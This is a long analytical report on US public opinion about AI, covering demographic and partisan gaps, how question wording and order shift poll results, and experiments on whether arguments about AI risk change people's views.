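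Under-30s were more negative than over-65s about AI's effect on all 13 areas of life that Annenberg asked about. The gap was 19 points on jobs, 22 on education, 28 on household utility costs and 32 on the environment. Older people were more often unsure, which accounts for some of these gaps but not most. Even on medical research, the area people are most hopeful about, 25% of under-30s expected harm, compared with 9% of over-65s. Fear about entry-level work would not by itself explain that difference, so young people's job worries look like part of a wider distrust, some of which may not concern AI at all. When the Axios poll asked young adults which party they trusted more to bring down the cost of living, the most common answer was "neither".

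### Women and men

Women view AI more negatively than men do, and the gap is wider on AI's effects than on its regulation. In March, 61% of women and 49% of men told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. Forty-four percent of women and 32% of men were very concerned about AI, while 31% of women and 40% of men were at least somewhat excited about it. But 75% of women and 72% of men thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

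Beatrice Magistro of Northeastern University and colleagues tried to explain the gap with a survey of about 3,000 Americans and Canadians in November 2023. Respondents rated, on a scale that runs up to ten, whether the risks of generative AI outweighed its benefits. NDTV reports averages of 4.87 for women and 4.38 for men, about half a point apart and both near the middle of the scale.

Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026) reports that women's greater aversion to risk accounted for part of the gap in scepticism between women and men, and their greater exposure to harms such as job displacement for another part. To measure risk aversion, the researchers offered a choice between a certain $1,000 and an even chance of $2,000 or nothing. The two are worth the same on average, so choosing the certain payment shows a dislike of uncertainty.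 Women and men responded similarly when job gains from AI were certain, but women became more sceptical when the gains were uncertain. That is good evidence that uncertainty matters, but it doesn't imply that the gap will close, since nobody can promise workers that AI will create jobs.

Quinnipiac found that 39% of employed women and 23% of employed men were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete. Women may be more exposed because they hold more of the jobs at risk, or women and men facing the same risk may describe it differently.

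Differences in AI use explain little of the 12-point gap between men and women on harm. Quinnipiac found 36% of employed men and 28% of employed women using AI at work. If users and non-users differed by 25 points on harm, as Annenberg's heavy users and non-users did on a similar question, that eight-point gap in use would account for about two of the 12 points. Worry may instead influence how much people use AI. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026), which draws on a survey that groups people by British social grades, found that among people worried about AI and mental health, 24% of men and 12% of women used generative AI frequently. Among those worried about disinformation, women and men used it equally.

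### Education, income and knowledge

College graduates are both more excited and more concerned about AI than other Americans. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 43% of graduates were at least somewhat excited about AI, compared with 31% of people without a degree, and 86% were at least somewhat concerned, compared with 77%. Graduates were less likely to expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives (51% vs. 58%) but more likely to think the government was doing too little to regulate it (80% vs. 71%).

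These answers are compatible, since someone can like AI and still distrust the people who make it. Half of employed graduates use AI at work, compared with 22% of other workers, so they have more reason to care whether it is reliable. Graduates are also more suspicious of the industry, and 54% of them think the people leading AI development do not represent their interests, compared with 43% of others.

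People with lower incomes are more pessimistic about AI, but views on regulation differ little by income. Among people in households earning less than $50,000, 60% expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life and 26% expected more good. In households earning above $200,000, a small part of the sample, the figures were 41% and 52%. About three-quarters of both groups thought the government was doing too little. YouGov found in May that 56% of people with family incomes under $50,000 worried about AI replacing jobs they relied on, compared with 47% of those who earned more. But in the Fox News poll of December 2025, 49% of voters earning over $50,000 expected AI to increase inequality, compared with 37% of those earning less. Perhaps many of the higher earners expect to be among those who benefit.

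Like graduates, people who feel they know a great deal about AI are both more excited and more worried about it. Half were very concerned, but 44% were also excited, compared with 12% of people who felt they knew hardly anything. They were more than twice as likely to say that AI's leaders did not represent them (64% against 29%). Quinnipiac asked people to rate their own knowledge rather than testing it, so these figures reflect confidence as much as understanding.

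### Democrats and Republicans

Democrats are now more worried about AI than Republicans, a reversal since 2021. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) reports that 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, counting independents with the party they lean towards. The shares were nearly equal in 2025, at 50% and 51%, and in 2026 they were 49% and 56%. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In 2026, 68% and 75% did.

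Since 2023, concern about AI has risen from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fallen 14 points among conservative Republicans, while moderates in both parties have not changed significantly. President Trump's return to office and his opposition to slowing AI could explain the Democratic rise, which began after 2024. They are a less likely explanation for the Republican fall, which had started by August 2024, though the first drop was only four points.

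CBS News reported from its September poll that views of AI do not closely follow age or party, which seems hard to square with AP-NORC's 22-point gap. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similarly large gap that month in the share calling AI's risks very serious. The size of the gap depends on the question:

| View, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
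|---|---|---|---|
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI (Quinnipiac, March) | 88% | 59% | 29 |
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov, September) | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, September) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov, July) | 68% | 56% | 12 |
| More harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac, March) | 59% | 52% | 7 |
| Regulation should put protecting the public first (Fox News, May) | 83% | 77% | 6 |
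| AI's effect on the country will be negative (Annenberg, June–July) | 41% | 36% | 5 |

The parties are close on whether AI is harmful and whether the public needs protection. They are furthest apart on whether the government is doing enough, a question that also lets respondents judge a Republican administration. The size of the gap also depends on whether only strong concern is counted. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned, a gap of 21 points, but the difference falls to 11 when those who were somewhat concerned are included. On foreign policy, majorities of the two parties take opposite sides. Fox News found in May that six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted to act alone.

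Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, used an April 2025 University of Massachusetts Amherst poll to argue that the parties agree. Strict regulation was supported by 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and party made no significant difference after the researchers adjusted for race, education, gender, income, age and ideology. But adjusting for ideology removes much of the difference between the parties, and Pew's figures suggest that opinion has been shifting along ideological lines.

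The gap between the parties has widened since 2025 on Pew's questions, but other surveys don't show a steady widening. In Annenberg's surveys, the gap on whether government had done too little to regulate AI was 24 points in spring and 22 in summer, essentially no change. AP-NORC's 22-point gap and YouGov's 12-point gap are not evidence of a widening between July and September, because they come from different pollsters.

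Age and party also overlap, and Pew's published figures give them separately, so the rises among under-30s and liberal Democrats may partly reflect the same people. Separating the effects of age and party would take several hundred respondents in each combination, and most of these polls have fewer than that under 30 in total.

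## How much do answers depend on the wording of the question?

The gap between Democrats and Republicans ranges from 5 to 29 points depending on the question, and overall results also vary by question. The cleanest way to measure the effect of wording is a split-ballot experiment, which gives different versions of a question to random parts of one sample. Any difference too large to be chance must then come from the wording. Differences between separate polls could instead come from the sample, the date or the interview method.

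### Reasons for a pause

In early April 2023 YouGov told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause of at least six months in developing some AI systems, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". In response, 69% supported a pause and 13% opposed it. The question gave only one side's reasons, so YouGov followed it with a split ballot of 1,000 adult citizens, in which different groups saw different wordings.

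| Version of the pause question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No context | 57% | 22% |
| Technology leaders' call and their reasons | 61% | 19% |
| The same, plus critics who said the letter overstated the risks | 60% | 20% |

YouGov's conclusion that wording seemed to have little effect is stronger than the experiment supports. With about 333 people per version, a gap between two versions has to reach seven or eight points to be distinguishable from chance. The largest gap was four points, but a true effect of ten points would fit these results.

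The version with only the leaders' reasons repeated the wording of the earlier poll, but support had fallen from 69% to 61%. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The new poll covered citizens instead of all adults, and it mentioned human extinction before asking about the pause, which should have increased support if it had any effect. YouGov noted that its earlier poll came shortly after the leaders' open letter, so support may have fallen because the letter was no longer prominent in the news. If so, the date of the poll affected the answers more than the wording did.

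Rethink Priorities asked about the pause later that month, telling respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and that others disagreed. 51% supported the pause, 25% opposed it and 20% chose a neutral answer. Among people who took a side, 67% backed the pause, compared with 72 to 76% in YouGov's three groups.

### What people hear first

YouGov's two polls also tested whether earlier questions had frightened people into saying they were concerned about extinction. In the first poll, the extinction question came after the pause question and one about AI overtaking human intelligence. In the second, YouGov dropped the intelligence question, moved the pause question later, and asked about AI alongside eight other threats to humanity. It also let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible, and 10% did. In both polls, 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would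 end the human race.

That is good evidence that the earlier questions had not produced the concern, but weaker evidence that 46% of Americans were really afraid, because the wording of the key question did not change. In the second poll, 25% were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity, and 10% were concerned about all nine threats. Naming a threat also seems to create concern. Before YouGov listed any causes, 43% were concerned about human extinction in general, but 66% were then concerned about nuclear weapons causing it, even though anyone worried about extinction from nuclear weapons should also be worried about extinction in general.

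Earlier questions sometimes shift answers. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which the technology trade association commissioned from the polling firm Morning Consult, asked 1,978 registered voters twice whether they preferred a single national policy on AI or fifty state policies. The share preferring a national policy was 71% at first and 75% after about a dozen more questions, nearly all of which stressed the drawbacks of state laws. TechNet put the 75% figure first in its findings. The rise was small, but people who have just given an answer may be reluctant to change it, so the same questions might have had a larger effect on people who had not already answered.

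Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment showed that the order of the answer options also matters. Pew Research Center (2026) swaps the order of "more jobs" and "fewer jobs" for some respondents to cancel such effects.

### The alternative on offer

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Five questions offered a forced choice between oversight and a lighter approach, and three asked about a single proposal.

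| Version | For oversight | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Support or oppose mandatory safety tests before release | 71% | 13% |
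| Support or oppose a formal review before release | 65% | 19% |
| Support or oppose government tests for national security risks | 59% | 23% |

The pro-oversight answer led on all eight questions, even the three support-or-oppose questions, which all gave arguments for both sides. But this is a weaker test of wording than it looks. AIPI describes some of its comparisons as split-sample experiments, but its published toplines show no subsamples for these questions, so everyone probably answered all eight. A person who has just backed one kind of review may back the next to be consistent. The versions also describe different policies, so the 19-point range reflects real preferences as well as wording.

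The alternative offered made a far larger difference when AIPI asked about a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's. Two questions described the ban in almost the same words. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. Similarly, 57% would keep new data centres out of their community if the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but only 38% would if the alternative was data centres with AI rules.

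These answers are consistent, since many people evidently prefer rules to a ban and a ban to no regulation. Anyone who most wanted a ban would have chosen it in both questions, so at most about a fifth of these voters can have ranked it first. A campaigner could still quote either 63% or 21% as support for a ban.

The polls on state AI laws can be reconciled in the same way. In the month of TechNet's poll, *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025), from the Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank, reported a YouGov survey commissioned by the institute. It found 57% against Congress using a military spending bill to block states from regulating AI, and 19% in favour. Three-quarters of voters thus appeared to want national rules, while most Americans opposed stopping the states. AIPI later offered a middle option, that states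 should be allowed to regulate AI until Congress passes a law, and half of likely voters chose it. Another 16% would bar states from regulating AI. Someone who chose the middle option could truthfully support national rules in TechNet's poll and oppose blocking the states in the institute's.

### Agreeing with both sides

Acquiescence, or automatic agreement, is hard to detect from a single question. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* describes a design by Hill and Roberts (2023) that detects it. They asked some people whether a claim such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" was true, and asked others whether it was true that he did not. Without acquiescence, the share calling the claim true should match the share calling its opposite false. In their 2020 US survey, the share calling claims true was about 15 points higher than the share calling their opposites false.

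Suppose a pollster splits a sample at random. In one half, 70% agree that AI does more harm than good, and in the other, 55% agree that AI does more good than harm. Both halves represent the same population, but the shares add up to 125%, so at least 25% of people would agree with whichever claim they heard. If this acquiescence inflates both figures equally, each is 12.5 points too high. The corrected shares are 42.5% for good and 57.5% for harm, compared with the 70% the pollster would have reported from the first question alone.

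A forced-choice question makes people pick one of the two claims, so the shares cannot add up to more than 100%. In the example, if everyone accepts at least one claim, 45% accept only the harm claim, 30% accept only the good claim and 25% accept both. The forced-choice result for harm would then be between 45% and 70%, depending on how the 25% choose, or 57.5% if they split evenly.

In the 2023 AIMS survey, the figures for and against regulation that slows AI added up to 108%. The same correction takes half of the 8-point excess off the 71% in favour, leaving about 67%, still a clear majority.

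People's tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content depends heavily on the survey panel. When researchers repeated the Hill and Roberts experiment in August 2025, the average gap between the two versions was about 12 points on Lucid/Cint, a marketplace for survey respondents, and 5 points on a higher-quality panel. Attention checks did not fully solve the problem. This matters for AIPI's June survey, which recruited through Cint and gave less weight to people who failed such checks. The survey used the agree/disagree format for its statements about a guaranteed off switch (86% agreed) and AI smarter than humans (82%), and for a statement that Congress should address the risk of losing control (84%).

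Half of a 12-point gap is six points, so the true figures may be nearer 80% than 86%. That is only a rough guide, because people probably guess more about obscure rumours than about off switches. The statement about Congress is also flawed because it combines two claims, that the risk is serious and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it, so a person who accepts only one has no accurate answer.

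### Leading introductions

Leading introductions can distort results more than acquiescence (the tendency to agree with a statement) does. In an experiment on the European Convention on Human Rights, YouGov asked a random third of its British respondents neutrally whether the United Kingdom should withdraw, and 20% said yes. Among another third, who read that leaving would give the country better control over who comes in and out, 38% agreed with leaving. On aid to Ukraine, switching from a balanced question to an agree/disagree statement raised the share who thought the government was doing too little by only five to seven points.

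YouGov chose the convention as an example of a subject on which most people have no firm opinion. California's SB 1047 is a similar case. The bill, which the state legislature debated in 2024, would have required developers of the largest AI models to take safety precautions. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) found 28% support and 46% opposition among 1,005 likely voters, a result that the California Chamber of Commerce publicised. Respondents had just read that AI could bring the state up to 11 million new jobs. They then read that the bill could make small start-ups pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for defying "state bureaucrats" and might drive companies away. The question gave no reason to support the bill and never mentioned safety. As The American Prospect pointed out, the bill covered only developers spending more than $100 million on training a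 model.

Advocates of the bill got very different answers. The AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) found 59% support and 20% opposition in July, after describing the bill's safety tests and the arguments on each side. The American Prospect reported that later polls by the institute found 65% and 70% support. It also reported 77% support in a poll commissioned by the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored the bill.

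Opponents had reason to doubt these figures too, so the institute wrote a new question with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of AI regulation. The question mentioned audits, a new state board, civil lawsuits, and the fear that the bill would harm open-source AI. According to the AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, in September 62% of 1,018 likely voters supported the bill and 25% opposed it. This result is the most credible, because each side could object to the other's wording. It suggests that the institute's July question had not inflated support much, although the bill had received more publicity by September.

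*Accidentally Leading Respondents*, an essay by a pollster, suggests checking whether respondents could guess the views of the person who wrote the question. If they could, some will give the answer they think the pollster wants. The essay advises advocacy groups that test their own wording in polls to treat the result as an upper limit on support rather than a measure of it. AIPI's off-switch figure and the Chamber's 46% opposition are best read as upper limits too.

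### What people picture when they hear "AI"

Even a fair question can mean different things to different people. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, by Second Raven, describes a survey of 500 American adults on 30 October 2025. Respondents first said whether they agreed with a statement Ipsos uses, that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. An AI interviewer then asked what they had pictured. Most had thought of tools such as ChatGPT, while others named virtual assistants, search engines, fitness trackers or medical devices.

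The sharper split was between people who thought only about AI's effects on themselves and the 36% who also considered society. In the first group, 62% agreed that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks and 10% disagreed. In the second, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. Second Raven concluded that what people had in mind entirely determined their answers, but its survey cannot show that because it did not assign anyone to think about society. People who already disliked AI may have been the ones who brought up job losses or surveillance. The gap between the two groups is much too large to be due to chance, but the second group contained only about 180 people, too few to tell whether its eight-point lead for disagreement was.

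Ipsos found Americans almost evenly divided in 2025, at 42% to 41%, but Second Raven's respondents agreed with the same statement by 50% to 20%. The same wording can therefore give different results when the sample or answer options differ.

The definition of AI in a question can change what people picture. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) asked participants to define AI and found that some described a sentient, autonomous being while others described computation. The two most effective definitions it tested made people less likely to think of AI as conscious. Such effects may help explain the gap between two polls from 2023. Early that year, Monmouth described AI as computers that can think for themselves and found that 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. A few months later, Rethink Priorities found 48%. Rethink Priorities also offered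 finer gradations of good and harm and recruited volunteers online, whereas Monmouth used a different sample, so it is unclear how much of the 39-point gap came from the description.

In GovAI's 2018 survey, replacing "AI" with "robots" made no detectable difference to how many people agreed that the technology needs careful management. More than four in five agreed overall, which left little room for a difference to show. In another experiment in the same survey, the term people saw ("AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics") changed which products they associated with it in nine cases out of ten. The word could still matter for a question on which opinion is divided, such as jobs.

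GovAI also varied the time frame in its question about whether automation and AI would create more jobs than they destroy. Some people read no time frame, and others read 10, 20 or 50 years. The answers did not differ significantly, so different time frames are less likely to explain the gaps between pollsters on job losses, though opinion has hardened since 2018.

### Which findings survive rewording

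Majority support for government safety rules holds up best across different wordings. It appears in forced choices, in questions that present both sides, and in the Change Research poll that mentioned falling behind China as a possible downside. The exact level of support is much less certain, since it ranges from about 60 to 80% across reasonably worded questions. In April 2023, support for a six-month pause ranged from 51 to 69% depending on the wording, but supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one in every version of the question.

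Support for a ban depends on whether people can choose strict rules instead. Views on whether AI does more good than harm depend on what people take AI to be and whether a neutral answer is available. Opinion on a particular bill can reverse when the slant of the question's introduction is reversed, and estimates of the chance of extinction fall from percentages to millionths when people answer in odds. A single figure on any of these topics is hard to interpret without the question that produced it. Even on topics where answers depend less on wording, a difference in wording is enough to explain a gap of five or six points between two polls.

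## Are these settled views, and can arguments change them?

Question wording can change answers partly because many people have not decided what they think before a pollster asks. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about how common this is and what such answers mean.

### Two explanations for unstable answers

The idea of nonattitudes comes from Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). He used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions three times, about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had flipped a coin.

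Converse proposed that some people have a firm opinion and keep it, while the rest answer at random. If a share *s* is firm, the share taking the same side twice is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2, because half of those answering at random match by luck. If 13 in 20 people took the same side twice, *s* is 0.3, so about three in ten had a firm opinion.

People's first answers predicted their third answers as well as their second answers did, which supported Converse's model. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their second answers should have predicted better. The model fitted almost perfectly on whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electricity, a question on which Converse thought fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion. It fitted other questions less well. People who had raised a subject unprompted elsewhere in the interview also gave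 much more stable answers about it.

*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, a reanalysis of the same interviews, rejected the claim that only 20 to 30% of Americans had true attitudes, arguing that people's answers can vary even when they have real attitudes. Zaller and Feldman (1992) offered an explanation in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*. They agreed that answers were unstable. In 1980, only 45 to 55% of people gave the same answer when two policy questions were repeated six months later, compared with about 30% expected by chance. But they thought most people have reasons for both sides of an issue, rather than no opinion, and answer pollsters by averaging whichever reasons come to mind. Reasons they have thought about recently come to mind most easily.

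In one study, a teacher interviewed in May emphatically wanted more government spending because schools were in crisis. A month later the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools. When interviewers asked people to talk through a question before answering it, about three-quarters showed some conflict or ambivalence.

People's answers to questions about AI may depend on what they have in mind when asked. A University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 American adults, conducted in October 2025, found that they saw both risks and benefits in the technology. A woman who has just read about AI detecting tumours may give a pollster a different answer from the one she would give after her brother lost his job to it, and both answers would be sincere.

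The most lopsided AI results allow a rough test of Converse's model. In Gallup's 2025 forced choice, 80% chose safety rules and 9% chose speed. People who answered at random should have split evenly between the two, so they can make up at most 18% of the sample. Random answers therefore can't explain most of the support for rules. That support could still be shallow, because safety is a reason that occurs to nearly everyone who hears the question.

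### What people know, and when they admit they don't

In 2026, 70% of Americans told Gallup they were somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. But tests suggest that people overestimate their knowledge. Conclusion's *The Netherlands fails the AI language test* (2026) reports that 1,000 Dutch people averaged 5.1 out of 10 on twenty statements about AI, although more than two-thirds had rated themselves as having at least basic proficiency. If people had to mark each statement true or false, guessing would have scored about 5. Conclusion is an IT company with an interest in finding that people need help, but the academic paper *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also reports a mismatch between what people say they know and what tests show.

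Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, reanalysed an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults that the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, ran with Tavern Research. Asked what happens when someone puts a question to a tool like ChatGPT, 45% thought it looked up an exact answer in a database and 21% thought it followed a script of prewritten responses. Chatbots generate their answers, so about two-thirds were wrong. This need not undermine their opinions about jobs, since a translator can know she is losing clients without knowing how the software works. It matters more for opinions about whether AI could escape human control, because that is hard to imagine if you think the program follows a script.

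More people say they have no view when a poll lets them. In a Pew survey that Good Morning America reported in June 2026, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was right and 2% said it was too slow. The remaining 16% must have been unsure or given no answer. In AP-NORC's September poll, almost everyone chose an answer, but the share saying "too fast" was about the same and the additional answers all went to the other two options. The polls were months apart and worded differently, but the comparison suggests that people without a view don't simply join the worried majority when they do choose an answer.

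On less familiar questions, almost half the sample can be undecided, as when Quinnipiac asked in March 2026 whether AI's leaders represented people's interests. Some people are unsure even about their own behaviour. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026) found that 10% did not know whether they had ever read the AI summary at the top of a search results page.

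### Asking the same people again

Only repeated interviews with the same people can show whether individuals keep their views, and most surveys of AI opinion were not designed for that. The AIMS survey excluded anyone who had taken an earlier wave, according to *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024). This keeps the samples comparable but means that no one's answers can be compared over time. Pew surveys the same panel repeatedly, but its published trend gives each year's totals, not how many people changed their answers.

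An average can stay the same while opinion changes. *Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery* (2026) gives the average answer to Pew's question on excitement and concern about AI as 2.27 in both 2021 and 2024. Pew's percentages produce those averages if "more excited" counts as 1, "more concerned" as 2 and "equally" as 3. Because that scale puts the mixed answer at one end, seven-point falls in the other two answers cancelled out a 14-point rise in "more concerned", even though at least 14% of the public had changed their answer.

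*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) surveyed the same 114 people three times over more than a year. Positive and negative attitudes to AI both declined, while people rated themselves as more dependent on it. The average score for positive attitudes fell from 3.90 to 3.65 between the last two rounds. The spread of individual changes was about twice the size of that fall, so if the changes followed a bell curve, roughly three people in ten became more positive. The sample is small and the study was about problematic use, so its figures are weak evidence about the whole public. But the decline in both kinds of attitude fits Zaller and Feldman's picture better than it fits a simple move from one side to the other.

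Opinion among the young looks the least settled. The share of under-30s telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good has risen 20 points since 2024, 11 of them in the last year. The share expecting AI to reduce jobs rose 13 points in that year. Firm opinions rarely change that fast, though young people may be forming them now.

### What a short argument does

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes four small polls of about 570 Americans in all. Respondents estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated it, and estimated the chance again.

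The first round surprised the organisers. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it, and many who lowered it had called the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts had listed counterarguments under each argument, and when it removed them, estimates rose overall. In the main round of 500 people, none of whom saw counterarguments, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points, from 24%. Chance could just about explain the gap between the roughly 100 people who moved up and the 75 who moved down.

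One argument was a control that said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as a reason to think advanced AI might threaten humanity. Respondents rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, but it ranked third from last at raising their estimates of the risk. Only about 45 people read each argument, so the exact order means little, but the ratings clearly did not distinguish relevant arguments from irrelevant text. One participant rated an argument four out of five for being compelling but cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

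Arguments about familiar human failings, such as people misusing dangerous tools or events moving too fast, raised estimates of the risk more than arguments about hostile machines. The appeal to expert opinion was the least effective. It cited experts who put the chance of extinction at around 5%, and a reader commenting on the results suggested that people had moved towards that number, which would mean a lower estimate for someone who started at 24%.

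AI Impacts calls its survey "small and scrappy". *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which aims to help campaigners mobilise the public, found a compatible result with 1,063 respondents. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group.

### Do extinction stories crowd out other worries?

Some critics of the focus on extinction argue that it distracts people from harms AI is already causing, such as bias and disinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw either no headlines or five headlines with opening sentences about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. These were real news items that ChatGPT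 had rewritten in one newspaper's style, so that differences in prose would not affect the result.

The catastrophic headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment they slightly raised it. The only sign that they distracted people from immediate harms came in the second experiment, where ratings of how serious those harms would be fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That drop was just short of significance after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment.

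In every group, people rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophe, but rated the impact of the two about equally high. Someone who took human extinction literally should rate it far worse than biased software, so many people were probably using the scale to say that an outcome would be bad, without comparing how bad each would be.

The ratings are also a lenient test of distraction, because a person can raise one without lowering another, whereas time and money spent on one risk can't be spent on another. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether extinction stories draw funding and regulators' attention away from present harms.

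### Longer messages

Longer texts seem to move people more. An experiment published in 2025 in the journal Science Communication gave members of an American online panel a mock news article of about 400 words. One version described AI's benefits for health care, jobs, safety and education, and the other covered the same topics negatively. A control group read only a short definition of AI.

All participants then rated AI's likely effects on those areas and on quality of life, from 1 to 7. The positive article raised the average rating by 0.40 points and the negative one lowered it by 0.80. The negative article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the positive one had no detectable effect on it. It may be easier to persuade people to support regulation than to oppose it, or people who expect more from AI may have just as much reason to want it supervised. However,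 Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* that positive and negative messages moved support for regulation in opposite directions. Their 2,142 respondents read only about AI's effect on the environment.

The mock-article effects are probably larger than they would be among ordinary readers. The researchers dropped anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, and ended up with 1,330 people in the control group but only 829 and 877 in the article groups. If the groups started at equal size, the rule removed about a third of the article readers and kept the more patient ones.

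In all these experiments, people read the message and gave their opinions in the same sitting. On Zaller and Feldman's account, a message should have the most influence then, because it is freshest in people's minds. The closest evidence that the effect fades is the drop in support for a pause between YouGov's two April 2023 polls, but YouGov did not question the same people both times.

### A talk at Harvard

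A live event can change people's views more than a headline can. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a public talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in Berkeley that warns of extinction from AI. He spoke for 13 minutes, talked for about 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took audience questions. Kestin and Soares report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

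Attendees estimated the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Of the 89 who answered both before and after, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| Had heard about the topic before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
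| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their views most, as one would expect if people with few reasons in mind adopt whichever ones they have just heard. The fall among experts amounts to two people. Participants were also asked how familiar they had been with the topic only after the event, so some who were impressed by the talk may have concluded that they had known little beforehand.

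These 89 people are not representative of the public. They chose to spend an evening on a book whose title states its conclusion, and nearly half said they already knew a great deal about the subject or were experts. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters who answered the same question in 2023. Only about half of the 180 attendees completed both surveys, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The study shows that an hour of argument can change the views of an interested audience by the end of that hour, but not how it would affect people who would never have come or what the audience thought by April.

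### Opinion after hearing both sides

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gives respondents the case for and against each proposal before asking for their verdict, so its surveys aren't one-sided like a talk or a mock article. In 2025 it asked about testing AI before release and about an international treaty against lethal autonomous weapons. The two main arguments against the treaty convinced 60% and 64% of respondents, but 74% still wanted the United States to pursue it.

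In the first AI Impacts round, by contrast, counterarguments reversed the effect of the arguments above them. The Maryland respondents were judging a policy rather than estimating a probability, and a person can accept that a test has drawbacks and still want it. But they gave no verdict before reading the arguments, so the survey cannot show whether the arguments changed anyone's mind. They also read the case in favour first in each debate, which may have helped the proposals a little. The program could measure the effect of the arguments by asking a random half of the sample for a verdict before they read any.

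The share of people favouring tests of AI before release hardly changed between 2024 and 2026, so this considered support does recur across surveys. Support was softer among people who followed the subject less. Nearly half of independents had heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI, compared with about three in ten of all respondents. Among independents, 63% backed the tests and a quarter rated the proposal "just tolerable".

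A deliberative poll goes further than a survey that presents arguments. Organisers question a random sample, bring its members together to discuss balanced briefing material and question experts, and then ask the original questions again. Comparing the answers shows how much opinion changed, and a second group that skips the discussion can show how much it would have changed anyway. Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab used this method in 2023 with people in four countries, but they asked how chatbots should behave, not whether to slow AI development.

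Citizens' assemblies are smaller, often with a few dozen members chosen partly by lot, who meet over several days and write recommendations. They can show what conclusions and compromises ordinary people reach when they have time and help, but they are a poor way to measure a nation's opinion. With 60 members, the margin of error on a vote would be almost 13 points even if the selection were perfectly random. To find out whether a change of mind lasts, researchers would have to interview the same people again some months later, after they had gone back to their usual news.

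## How are polls used in policy fights, and do officials share the public's views?

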